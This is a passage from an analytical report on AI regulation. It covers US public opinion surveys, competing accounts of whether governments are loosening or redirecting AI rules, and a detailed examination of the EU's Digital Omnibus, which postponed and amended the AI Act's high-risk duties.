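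| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%; develop fast 9% |
| Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 US adults, July–August 2025 | Must AI that makes important decisions about people pass a government test before use? | 79% in favour |
| Swartz | 2,702 registered US voters, April 2026 | Do you want stricter AI rules even if the US might lose its lead to China? | Majority in favour |

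The Program for Public Consultation ran the most demanding test, asking respondents to judge arguments for and against testing and audits of AI used in areas such as hiring, banking and welfare, which are close to the EU's list of high-risk uses. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, while 77 to 84 percent found the arguments in favour convincing. The sample came from opt-in online panels, so it may be less representative than Annenberg's, which came from a probability-based panel.

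Mentioning a downside does change some answers. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, the share of Americans who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership, though half still preferred limits. Answers also depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when voters could choose safety standards instead.

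The reply about costs is therefore only partly right. Majorities still want rules when a question mentions slower progress or a lost lead, but those effects are vague, and people might answer differently if they faced a higher price or lost access to a useful product. None of these surveys covers the EU or includes a question about a delay. Someone could want AI tested before use and still accept a sixteen-month wait while standards bodies finish their work.

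The surveys also show less support for international agreements, which would be the natural way to stop a race between governments. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered US voters, reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

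## The case that rules are being rescheduled and redirected

Supporters and opponents of lighter rules mostly agree that governments have been loosening them. A third group thinks this is only part of what has happened. EU institutions argue that a duty postponed to a fixed date is still a duty. Several scholars, writing mainly about the United States, argue that governments are easing general rules while adding controls on the most capable models and rules against specific harms. The two arguments are independent. Someone could think, for example, that the EU has only changed its timetable but Washington has given up on regulation.

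### A later date

When the European Commission announced the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, an official told reporters that "simplification is not deregulation", according to To Vima's *EU Delays High Risk AI Rules to 2027 After Tech Pushback*. In the recitals of the final law, the European Union blames the delay on late standards and unprepared national authorities, and says it wants to make the AI Act easier to follow without lowering protection.

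The strongest evidence for this account is that the Council and the European Parliament both chose fixed start dates for the high-risk duties. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, they rejected the Commission's proposal that the duties apply within six or twelve months of its own decision that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament's committees backed the fixed dates in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. They wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

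Some lawyers saw even the Commission's original plan this way. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) describes it as "calibration, not capitulation". The law firm argues that strict enforcement would not have started immediately anyway, because national authorities still had to hire and train staff and, as the GDPR has shown, large fines come only after long investigations. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* adds that the final law did not suspend or defer duties that already applied, such as the bans.

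The argument works for the dates in the Omnibus, but two other changes count as loosening whatever happens to the timetable. Since February 2025, companies had to make sure their staff understood AI. Now they must take measures to support their staff's learning, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers set no date for restoring the original duty. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, again with no end date.

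### Aims and means

A government can change the aims of its AI policy, or how it pursues them, without regulating less. The legal scholar Pierre Larouche separates aims from methods in *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. He lists six aims that governments typically share: preventing harm, protecting fundamental rights, promoting innovation, supporting industry, managing AI's effects on areas such as jobs and health care, and protecting national security. Governments rank these aims differently, and their priorities change over time.

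Larouche thinks governments can pursue these aims in two main ways. They can control AI directly, through regulation and similar instruments. They can also influence how much power private companies hold and how widely that power is spread, for example through competition law. Each government then decides whether it wants common rules with other countries, and if so, which countries. Combining the two approaches gives four possible positions.

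| | Private power dispersed, or subordinate to the state | Private power concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong state control** | China; the US is moving this way | The EU, judged by the AI Act alone |
| **Weak state control** | Where Larouche wants the EU to go, with low to moderate control | How many governments see the present situation |

The EU's competition law and its Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest online platforms, push it towards the left of the table. Larouche places Britain on the right with Canada, Japan and Singapore, where there is somewhat more state control than in the bottom cell. These countries can neither closely control nor break up the powerful, mostly foreign AI companies they face, so they rely on guidance, existing law and dialogue with industry.

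In Larouche's account, the United States has changed course twice since 2024. Biden wanted more control over AI companies. In the first half of 2025, the Trump administration dropped his safety policy but continued the antitrust cases against large technology firms, in effect betting that competition would reduce some of the risks. Then, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, it sought to influence the whole production chain, from energy and chips to software and standards, mainly to win a race with China. Larouche therefore thinks the plan should not be read as conventional free-market deregulation. He also notes that American states continue to regulate AI safety.

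Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of Biden's presidency, reaches a similar conclusion in *The mirage of AI deregulation* (2026). She accepts that Trump rescinded Biden's AI safety policies, but finds the label "deregulatory" misleading. She describes the result as a kind of hyper-regulation, in which the federal government overrides the states and shapes the industry through investments in private firms, immigration controls and research funding. Maroussia Lévesque and Sacha Alanoca likewise argue that both the Biden and Trump administrations heavily shaped AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI* (2025).

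Much of this disagreement is about what counts as regulation. If visas and research grants count, so does nearly everything a government does about AI, and no government could deregulate. Some of the controls also predate the change they are supposed to explain. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) traces the American restrictions on advanced chips to 2022, so they were in place before Biden signed his order on AI safety and remained after Trump revoked it. The restrictions show that the United States never had a free market in AI, but not that it replaced one kind of rule with another.

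State control does not necessarily protect the public. A government can decide who may buy advanced chips and still do nothing for someone refused a loan by a faulty program. Larouche himself writes that Washington has downgraded safety concerns "to say the least", and that the EU now gives innovation more weight relative to preventing harm and protecting rights. His framework therefore supports part of the case that governments are withdrawing protections, though he rejects the usual description of American policy.

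It is also hard to tell from the framework who is in charge when the state and the largest companies work closely together. The state may be directing the companies, or the companies may have captured the state. Larouche leans towards the first reading, partly because the Action Plan says so little about leading companies. That is weak evidence, since a company with influence over a government plan has little reason to want its name in it. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project behind the paper, although CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents. Larouche recommends strong enforcement of competition law against large technology firms.

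### Similar designs in Europe and America

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), by Joseph Dunne, a research professor at George Washington University, argues that EU and US rules are becoming more alike. It compares the EU's AI Act with the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that a Republican and a Democrat in Congress circulated in June 2026. The draft would write some states' rules for frontier developers into federal law and displace other state laws.

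Dunne, like Smuha, sees the AI Act as a product safety law, and he thinks the American draft follows the same pattern, although people usually contrast a European approach based on rights with an American one based on markets. Both texts define which AI they cover and who is responsible for it, require a check against safety requirements before release, and require companies to report serious incidents to a public authority that can enforce the rules. He finds the American check "more onerous" because an independent organisation would have to carry it out, while the EU lets a manufacturer declare that its own product complies.

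That comparison is imperfect because the American draft covers frontier models, whereas the European self-declaration applies to high-risk systems such as recruitment software. The closest European equivalent to the draft is the set of duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Dunne treats general-purpose AI as an exception to the product pattern. The European Union also requires outside assessment in some cases, including for certain biometric systems. The American text is still a discussion draft and isn't binding.

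Dunne's better evidence is the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for frontier developers. The newest, which the Illinois governor signed on 6 July 2026, made Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits. But Dunne also says that Trump's December 2025 order got several other states, including Colorado and Utah, to repeal or narrow AI legislation. The convergence he describes mostly concerns the most capable models. The EU has postponed its rules for software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and Colorado has cut its own.

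The redirection argument also rests on new rules against specific harms. The Omnibus bans AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent. According to CERRE, a 2025 Texas law prohibits systems that encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Such rules are easier to understand than a general duty to manage risk, and a victim can more easily show that a company broke them. However, they cover only the harms that lawmakers have already noticed. A general duty makes companies look for other harms too, so a country that replaces it with specific bans can end up protecting people less, even if it has more AI laws.

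### Losses that outlast a delay

Even if the rules are only rescheduled, people harmed before the new date lose their protection, and some of that loss may be lasting. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. The Omnibus clarified that one lawful sale before that date is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. Suppose a company first sells a recruitment program to private employers in March 2027. Under the original timetable, it would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first sale. Under the new one, it can keep selling that version after December 2027 without meeting them.

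Defenders of the delay can reply that the old date would have protected people less than it seemed to, because companies would have had no finished standards to follow and authorities would have taken time to open cases. Discrimination and data protection law still apply in the meantime, and few companies leave their software unchanged for long. These points reduce the loss, but some companies obey a law before anyone threatens them with a fine, and the people affected by their products lose that early protection. Xiaotong Sun, writing for the University of Turku, accepts that longer timelines may be a sensible response to bottlenecks, but warns that they could leave people less protected "during a critical period of AI deployment" and that adaptation could become a euphemism for retreat.

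A legislature that has postponed a duty can postpone it again or drop it. Colorado, for example, passed a law in 2024 on AI used in important decisions in areas such as employment, housing and insurance. Under pressure from industry and the federal government, it delayed the law's start. On 14 May 2026, it removed the requirements for risk management and impact assessments, as CERRE recounts, and instead gave consumers a way to request human review of automated decisions.

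The EU replies that its new dates are fixed and that moving them would take another law, but the original dates were also fixed, and lawmakers moved them days before the main one arrived. The new dates will be more believable if the preparations stay on schedule. The EU told the Commission to have support for companies ready in time "to avoid further delays", and set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on high-risk AI in regulated products. If the guidelines or the standards are late, companies will have the same argument for a postponement that they had in 2025.

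### Requests and orders

In the United States, critics can object that much of the new federal activity is voluntary. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that invites companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, calls this a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. The order requests access to the models themselves, which is more demanding than Biden's requirement that developers report their safety test results, but companies don't have to comply. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the text explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

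The public also can't judge how well the arrangement works. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Companies may have little real choice about whether to cooperate. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The department later reversed its decision on one of them, Fable 5. A company that has seen this has a strong reason to cooperate when officials ask to test its next model.

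Pressure of this kind may make companies more careful, but unlike a written rule, it doesn't let companies plan in advance or let outsiders check whether the government is applying it fairly. Nelson makes this criticism when she writes that the administration favours executive discretion over public accountability. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are binding, so the objection doesn't apply to them. They are better evidence of redirection than anything the federal government has done, although the administration opposes such state laws.

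### What each view predicts

A postponed deadline or a renamed institute can fit more than one of the three views, so they are easier to tell apart by what they imply about later events. The case for lighter rules is mainly about the effects on business and the public, and it could be right alongside either of the others. People who think governments are withdrawing protections expect one cut to lead to the next, a race to the bottom that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) also describes. If governments are instead redirecting their rules, safety work that disappears from the summits should continue elsewhere, such as at the OECD or in the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. In the EU, the clearest test is whether the first high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, which is still a year away.

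| | Lighter rules are needed | Protections are being withdrawn | Rules are being rescheduled and redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Delay alone helps companies little; deeper cuts raise investment and adoption | Lawmakers delay or cut the high-risk duties again | High-risk duties start on the new dates, and authorities enforce the new bans |
| **UK** | Trials under relaxed rules bring useful products to market without more harm | Trials weaken existing protections, and binding rules for frontier developers never arrive | Exemptions stay few and temporary, while regulators act on specific harms |
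| **US** | Fewer state rules speed up adoption, and existing law deals with the harms | Washington blocks state laws without replacing them, and federal testing shrinks | Binding rules for frontier developers survive in the states or become federal law, and federal testing continues for security reasons |
| **Summits** | A focus on growth spreads the benefits of AI at little cost to safety | Governments and companies let earlier safety commitments lapse | Safety work continues in other international bodies |

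## What the EU postponed, cut and added

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amends the AI Act in 43 numbered points and makes smaller changes to EU laws on civil aviation and machinery. One round of talks failed on 28 April 2026 (Gibson Dunn, *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement*, 2026), and negotiators reached a deal on 6 May. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the main duties for high-risk AI systems would have started.

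### Old and new dates

| Rule | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and exams | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| At least one AI sandbox running in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
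| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

The high-risk delay covers organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers, for example, has until December 2027 to assess the effect on their fundamental rights. The sandbox delay instead postpones a duty on governments, which deprives companies of help but does not reduce protection for the public.

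Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the Commission's plan for the high-risk rules, which set latest start dates but let the duties start sooner if standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and the Council fixed the start at those latest dates, which gives companies certainty but rules out an earlier start. Lawmakers were stricter than the Commission on marking AI-generated content, where the Commission wanted to give existing systems until February 2027.

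Two deadlines in 2030 predate the delay. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, a date the 2024 Act had already set, although the law firm Cooley lists it as an extension. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, migration and policing have until the end of that year to comply.

### What started on time

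Several duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned. Companies must now tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and must label deepfakes. Generative systems that first went on sale on or after that date must mark their output from the start. According to the European Commission, enforcement also began that day for the bans, the transparency rules, the staff literacy duty and the rules for general-purpose models.

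### Lighter duties

The 2024 Act only required companies to ensure sufficient AI literacy "to their best extent", so the new, weaker duty is a smaller change than it first appears. Lewis Silkin (2026) interprets the new wording as requiring companies to document training but not to certify each employee's competence, and notes that organisations using high-risk systems will still face more specific training requirements. In March 2026, the European Parliament (2026) backed wording that would have moved the duty from companies to the Commission and member states, but the final law keeps an obligation on companies and gives the Commission and member states a supporting role.

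The EU's data protection bodies, like the campaigners, had opposed the Commission's plan to end registration for systems that companies judge not to be high-risk. They argued that it would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. Under the final law, a company must still register such a system and state which exemption it relies on, but it no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. The change weakens public scrutiny more than official supervision, because national authorities can ask for the full assessment but journalists and campaigners can't.

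The EU has extended its relief for smaller firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown its definition of a small or medium-sized business. They employ fewer than 750 people and have a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They can use a simplified form for technical documentation and get priority access to a new EU-level sandbox. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can also run a simpler quality management system, an option the 2024 Act reserved for the smallest firms.

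The maximum fines for small mid-caps fall too. For most breaches, large companies face a limit of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small mid-caps now face the lower of the two. A mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that breaks a high-risk duty therefore faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million. Lawmakers did not extend this lower limit to mid-caps that break one of the Act's bans. Most of the duties on these companies remain in place.

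### Overlap with product law

The Omnibus moves AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as the rules for AI in other regulated products. If it meets the deadline and the requirements are equivalent, manufacturers will follow one law instead of two and the public will lose little protection. If it misses the deadline, only the existing machinery rules will apply to AI in machinery.

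Some people wanted to move more products out of the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports that Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned about moving toys. If a chatbot in a doll then told a child to do something harmful, she said, nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until lawmakers had updated the toy safety rules. The final law moved only machinery, so toys and medical devices remain under the Act.

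The Commission can still limit individual AI Act requirements for those products where product law already gives equivalent or better protection. It must identify these cases by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus requires that the limits not reduce the overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's decisions. How far the requirements are relaxed will depend largely on how strictly the Commission interprets "equivalent".

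The narrower definition of a safety component still covers AI that only makes a lift more comfortable to ride, if its failure would endanger people. Lawmakers also decided that AI no longer counts as high-risk just because it is inside a product that needs outside assessment only for other risks, such as radio interference.

### Sensitive data and bias

A company can't find out whether a hiring tool rejects too many disabled applicants unless it knows which applicants are disabled. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on disability, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. The 2024 Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed the data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends the exception to developers and users of any AI system or model.

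Parliament and the Council restored the condition that the use of the data be "strictly necessary", which the Commission had proposed to loosen. A company must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict and document access, keep the data from third parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

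This change loosens a privacy rule, but it could also help people who face discrimination. Whether it does depends on companies choosing to use the new permission, because the change adds no duty to test for bias. Developers of high-risk systems can already use the data, but the AI Act doesn't require them to look for bias until December 2027.

### The new bans

On 2 December 2026 the EU added a ninth banned practice to the AI Act's original eight (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. It followed an outcry over users creating thousands of nude images of people, including children, with Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X (The Brussels Times,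 *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

A developer breaks the ban by selling a system designed to make such material. It also breaks the ban if its general image tool lacks reasonable safeguards and users can predictably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes. A business or public body that uses AI breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the material. The Act doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, so national criminal law applies instead to someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home.

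Soares describes concerns at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, that earlier drafts did not explain how good a developer's safeguards had to be, and that checking consent could itself threaten people's privacy. The final recitals partly address the first concern. They list measures such as cleaning training data, filtering output and detecting abuse, which are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recitals also require systems meant for consensual intimate images to collect proof of consent, so the privacy concern remains.

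The ban applies to systems already on the market. Breaches carry the Act's heaviest fines, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Enforcement will be uneven at first. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on its draft law.

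### More power for the AI Office

Belgium's delay matters less for Grok than for a small "undressing" app, because the Omnibus puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of AI built into very large online platforms. The Office also becomes the sole supervisor of AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model. National authorities still supervise some areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, border control and the courts, as well as most organisations that use these systems but did not develop them.

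In these cases the AI Office can demand information, enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order access to a company's AI systems. If a company refuses to submit to an investigation or obey a decision, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

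Part of this change simply moves work from national authorities to Brussels. It will strengthen supervision only if the Office has enough staff to use its powers. The Omnibus calls for "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

The 2024 Act already required AI suppliers to cooperate with companies that turn their systems into high-risk ones. The Omnibus adds detail to this duty and a fine for suppliers that don't comply. Suppliers must give these companies the documentation they need, warn them of known failures and allow technical access for testing, unless they had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

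### Systems already on the market

The delay's most lasting effect comes from Article 111, which exempts high-risk systems already on sale until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus applies this exemption to a whole "type and model", so it also covers copies sold later. Cooley's *Proposed ‘Digital Omnibus on AI’ Will Impact Businesses’ AI Compliance Roadmaps* (2025) calls this a significant departure from the approach for hardware products. Under EU product law, each unit must normally meet the rules in force when it goes on the market.

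The start date is also the cut-off for the exemption, so postponing the duties exempts more systems. The 2024 Act set the cut-off for both classes of high-risk AI at 2 August 2026. It is now 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other Annex III systems. For AI inside regulated products it is 2 August 2028, two years later than before, although the duties for these products were postponed by only one year.

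Existing AI systems eventually have to comply, except high-risk systems for private customers, which have no final deadline. The consolidated law in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027.

A significant change means the same in substance as a "substantial modification", according to the European Commission's *Recital 177*. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives the examples of a new operating system or software architecture, if the change could affect whether the system complies with the Act. A new intended purpose also counts. When a system keeps learning after sale, changes do not count if the developer planned them and they were part of the system's original assessment. That exception is hard to apply to an exempt system, which never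 had such an assessment.

### A hiring tool first sold in November 2027

Suppose a company develops software that ranks job applicants and first sells it to a private employer on 15 November 2027. The software includes a chatbot that answers applicants' questions.

| Event | Duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| First sale, 15 November 2027 | The bans, the staff literacy duty and the duty to identify the chatbot as AI apply. The high-risk duties do not. |
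| High-risk rules start, 2 December 2027 | Any new hiring tool of this kind must meet them. This one is exempt. |
| The developer fixes a spelling mistake in the interface, March 2028 | The exemption continues. |
| The developer rebuilds the ranking software, June 2028 | The changed version must meet the high-risk rules in full. |
| Another employer buys the unchanged version, 2029 | The developer and the new employer are both exempt. |
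| Deadline for systems intended for public authorities, 2 August 2030 | A version intended for city councils must comply even if its design has not changed. |

The developer would have to assess the rebuilt tool before selling it. It would also have to manage the tool's risks, check its data for bias, keep records and allow a person to oversee its decisions. The employer would have to tell applicants that it was using a high-risk system, and a rejected applicant could ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. None of this would have applied if the developer had instead rebuilt the software and put it on sale on 1 December 2027.

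Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the transition rule gives companies an incentive to sell early, particularly with the riskiest systems, which carry the most duties. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that many of the high-risk systems sold before December 2027 would never have to comply. The rule also discourages improvement, because a significant redesign brings the full set of duties. If the developer finds that its tool disadvantages older applicants and fixing it requires such a redesign, the developer can avoid those duties by leaving the tool alone.

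Vranken's prediction depends on old versions staying on sale for a long time. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses that AI systems change frequently as technology and commercial practice develop. Many tools will probably lose the exemption within a few years, but a developer could split a redesign into small updates and argue that none was significant.

### Other protection for a rejected applicant

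An applicant who suspects that the tool treated her unfairly still has rights under older laws. EU equality law bans discrimination in hiring on grounds including sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the law requires the employer to prove that it did not discriminate.

Those facts are hard to find. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could count as evidence of discrimination. An applicant also can't see how the software ranked everyone else. A tool could reject women twice as often as equally qualified men, and none of the women would have a way to notice.

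The GDPR lets a job applicant ask what personal data the employer holds about her. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they seriously affect someone, and the law's recitals give online recruitment without human involvement as an example. Such decisions are legal only in limited circumstances, including when the applicant explicitly consents, and she can usually demand that a person review the result. If a recruiter makes the final choice, the employer may argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. The Court of Justice limited that defence in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply when a recruiter simply accepts the software's ranking.

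These laws give the applicant a remedy after something has gone wrong. The high-risk rules would require the developer to check for bias before the first sale and keep records that an investigator could later use. The European Commission says that existing law gives some protection but is insufficient for the specific challenges of AI. It gives hiring as an example of where unfair treatment can be hard to detect.

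Equality bodies face a related problem, because the Omnibus only gives them access to documents that the AI Act requires, and an exempt hiring tool will have few of those. These bodies can get the documents through the authority that supervises the AI system, which must request them from the company if necessary. They also keep any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly.

### The withdrawn liability directive

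The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier to sue for harm caused by AI. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. Courts could have presumed causality in some cases and ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

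The withdrawal matters for the delay, although withdrawing a proposal is not strictly loosening. For high-risk systems, the directive largely relied on the AI Act to define fault, so a claimant suing a developer would have had to show a breach of certain AI Act duties before a court could presume the rest. A developer whose tool is exempt has no such duties to breach, so the applicant in the hiring example would have had to prove a breach of some other law. A court order for evidence might have helped her do so.

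The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon close part of the gap for other victims. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It eases the burden of proof in complicated cases, but it only compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who misses out on a job because of a biased ranking can't use it.

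### How much is delay and how much is removal

The Omnibus mainly delays the rules for high-risk AI. Lawmakers kept the main requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, so Gibson Dunn's description of the law as "a deferral rather than a dismantling" is accurate for these. The permanent cuts mostly affect smaller duties, such as staff literacy and the details in the public register, though the narrower definition of a safety component could matter more.

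The transition rule can turn a delay into a lasting exemption. People who apply for jobs in 2027 will lack the protection, though later applicants may get it. But exempt hiring software can stay exempt for as long as its developer keeps selling the same design to private employers. The Omnibus extended this exemption to every hiring, credit or insurance system that first goes on sale in the 16 months between the old and new start dates.

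Nobody can yet say how many systems will be exempt. Developers don't have to enter exempt systems in the EU's database, so the number may never appear in official figures. A broad definition of "significant change" would bring most of these systems under the rules within a few product updates, while a narrow one would leave many exempt for years. In June 2026, the AI Office was still writing its guidelines on the definition, according to CERRE.

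## Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU says it postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities weren't ready. In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, it adds that keeping the August 2026 start would have raised costs too much. Critics suspect that lobbying by technology companies or trade pressure from Washington mattered more. These explanations could all be partly true, but they imply different things about which duties the EU would postpone.

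### How a standard turns a duty into a procedure

The AI Act requires a developer of hiring software to examine its training data for bias. It doesn't specify which groups to compare, how to measure a difference between them or what records to keep. A technical standard can set out a procedure for each, and an assessor can then check whether the developer followed it.

Following a standard is voluntary, and a company that does so is presumed to comply only with the legal requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission explains in its request for the AI standards. A company can also comply in its own way, but it then has to work out what the law requires, and an authority may disagree. Late standards therefore made compliance more expensive and less certain, but seldom impossible. The delay mattered most for biometric systems, whose developers need an outside assessor unless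 they apply harmonised standards or official substitutes.

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, write the standards through a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. The committee told officials from the member states that its participants come from more than 20 countries and include companies, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs, who have to agree on the text (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The Commission then reviews each published standard, according to its *General FAQ*. The legal presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

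### How late the standards were

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. That would have given companies about 16 months to prepare before the duties were due to start in August 2026. A new request in 2025 moved the deadline to that same month. By September 2025 the committee expected to deliver only the first standards in the second half of 2026.

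The committee told the Council of the EU that the subject was complex, that consensus took time and that many of the committee's experts had never drafted a standard. Smith adds that some of the Act's requirements had no equivalent in existing international work.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the public consultation went well, in which case the committee would deal with any comments in the next version.

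Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) shows how far the work had got three weeks before the original start date.

| Standard | Position on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved, awaiting publication |
| Risk management, cybersecurity, logging, taxonomy | In public consultation |
| Computer vision | Consultation finished, committee reviewing comments |
| Bias; data quality and governance | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

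The quality management standard, EN 18286, came out later that month. It covers how a developer organises its governance, documentation and control of a system over its life, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The official explanation is accurate on this point, because under the original timetable the duties would have begun before any standard gave companies the legal presumption.

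### Authorities and guidance

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to *European Parliament Votes Today on Critical EU AI Act Delays*, an article on the technology website FoxxeLabs, though its count is no substitute for an official one. Without an authority, companies have nobody to ask about unclear cases, and people who complain may get no answer.

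The governments that missed this deadline also sit in the Council, which approved the delay. The Commission, too, missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The EU's own institutions therefore caused part of the problem that the delay was meant to solve. The EU also had an alternative to a long delay. If the standards bodies don't deliver on time, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", which have much the same legal effect as harmonised standards. These would have taken time to write, and the Commission may have lacked the expertise.

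The Commission did not compare such alternatives in an impact assessment. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission considered the amendments "technical in nature". It also reports the Commission's estimate that they would save up to €429.5 million a year. The new timeline accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. Another €222.75 million, more than half of the maximum, came from the Commission's plan to end companies' duty to train their staff in AI, which was unrelated to missing standards.

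Those savings were part of a wider programme to cut burdens on business across EU law, which the Commission had promised in February 2025, following the Draghi report. The late standards can explain the postponement, but not the whole package.

### What companies asked for and what they spent

In July 2025 more than 40 executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on both the high-risk duties and those for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. Markeviciute reported that in late October the Commission still said it was not considering one. Three weeks later it proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

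That reversal looks like a concession to industry, but in June 2025, before the letter, the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, had said she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were late. Companies had been making the same argument, so the order of events doesn't show who persuaded whom.

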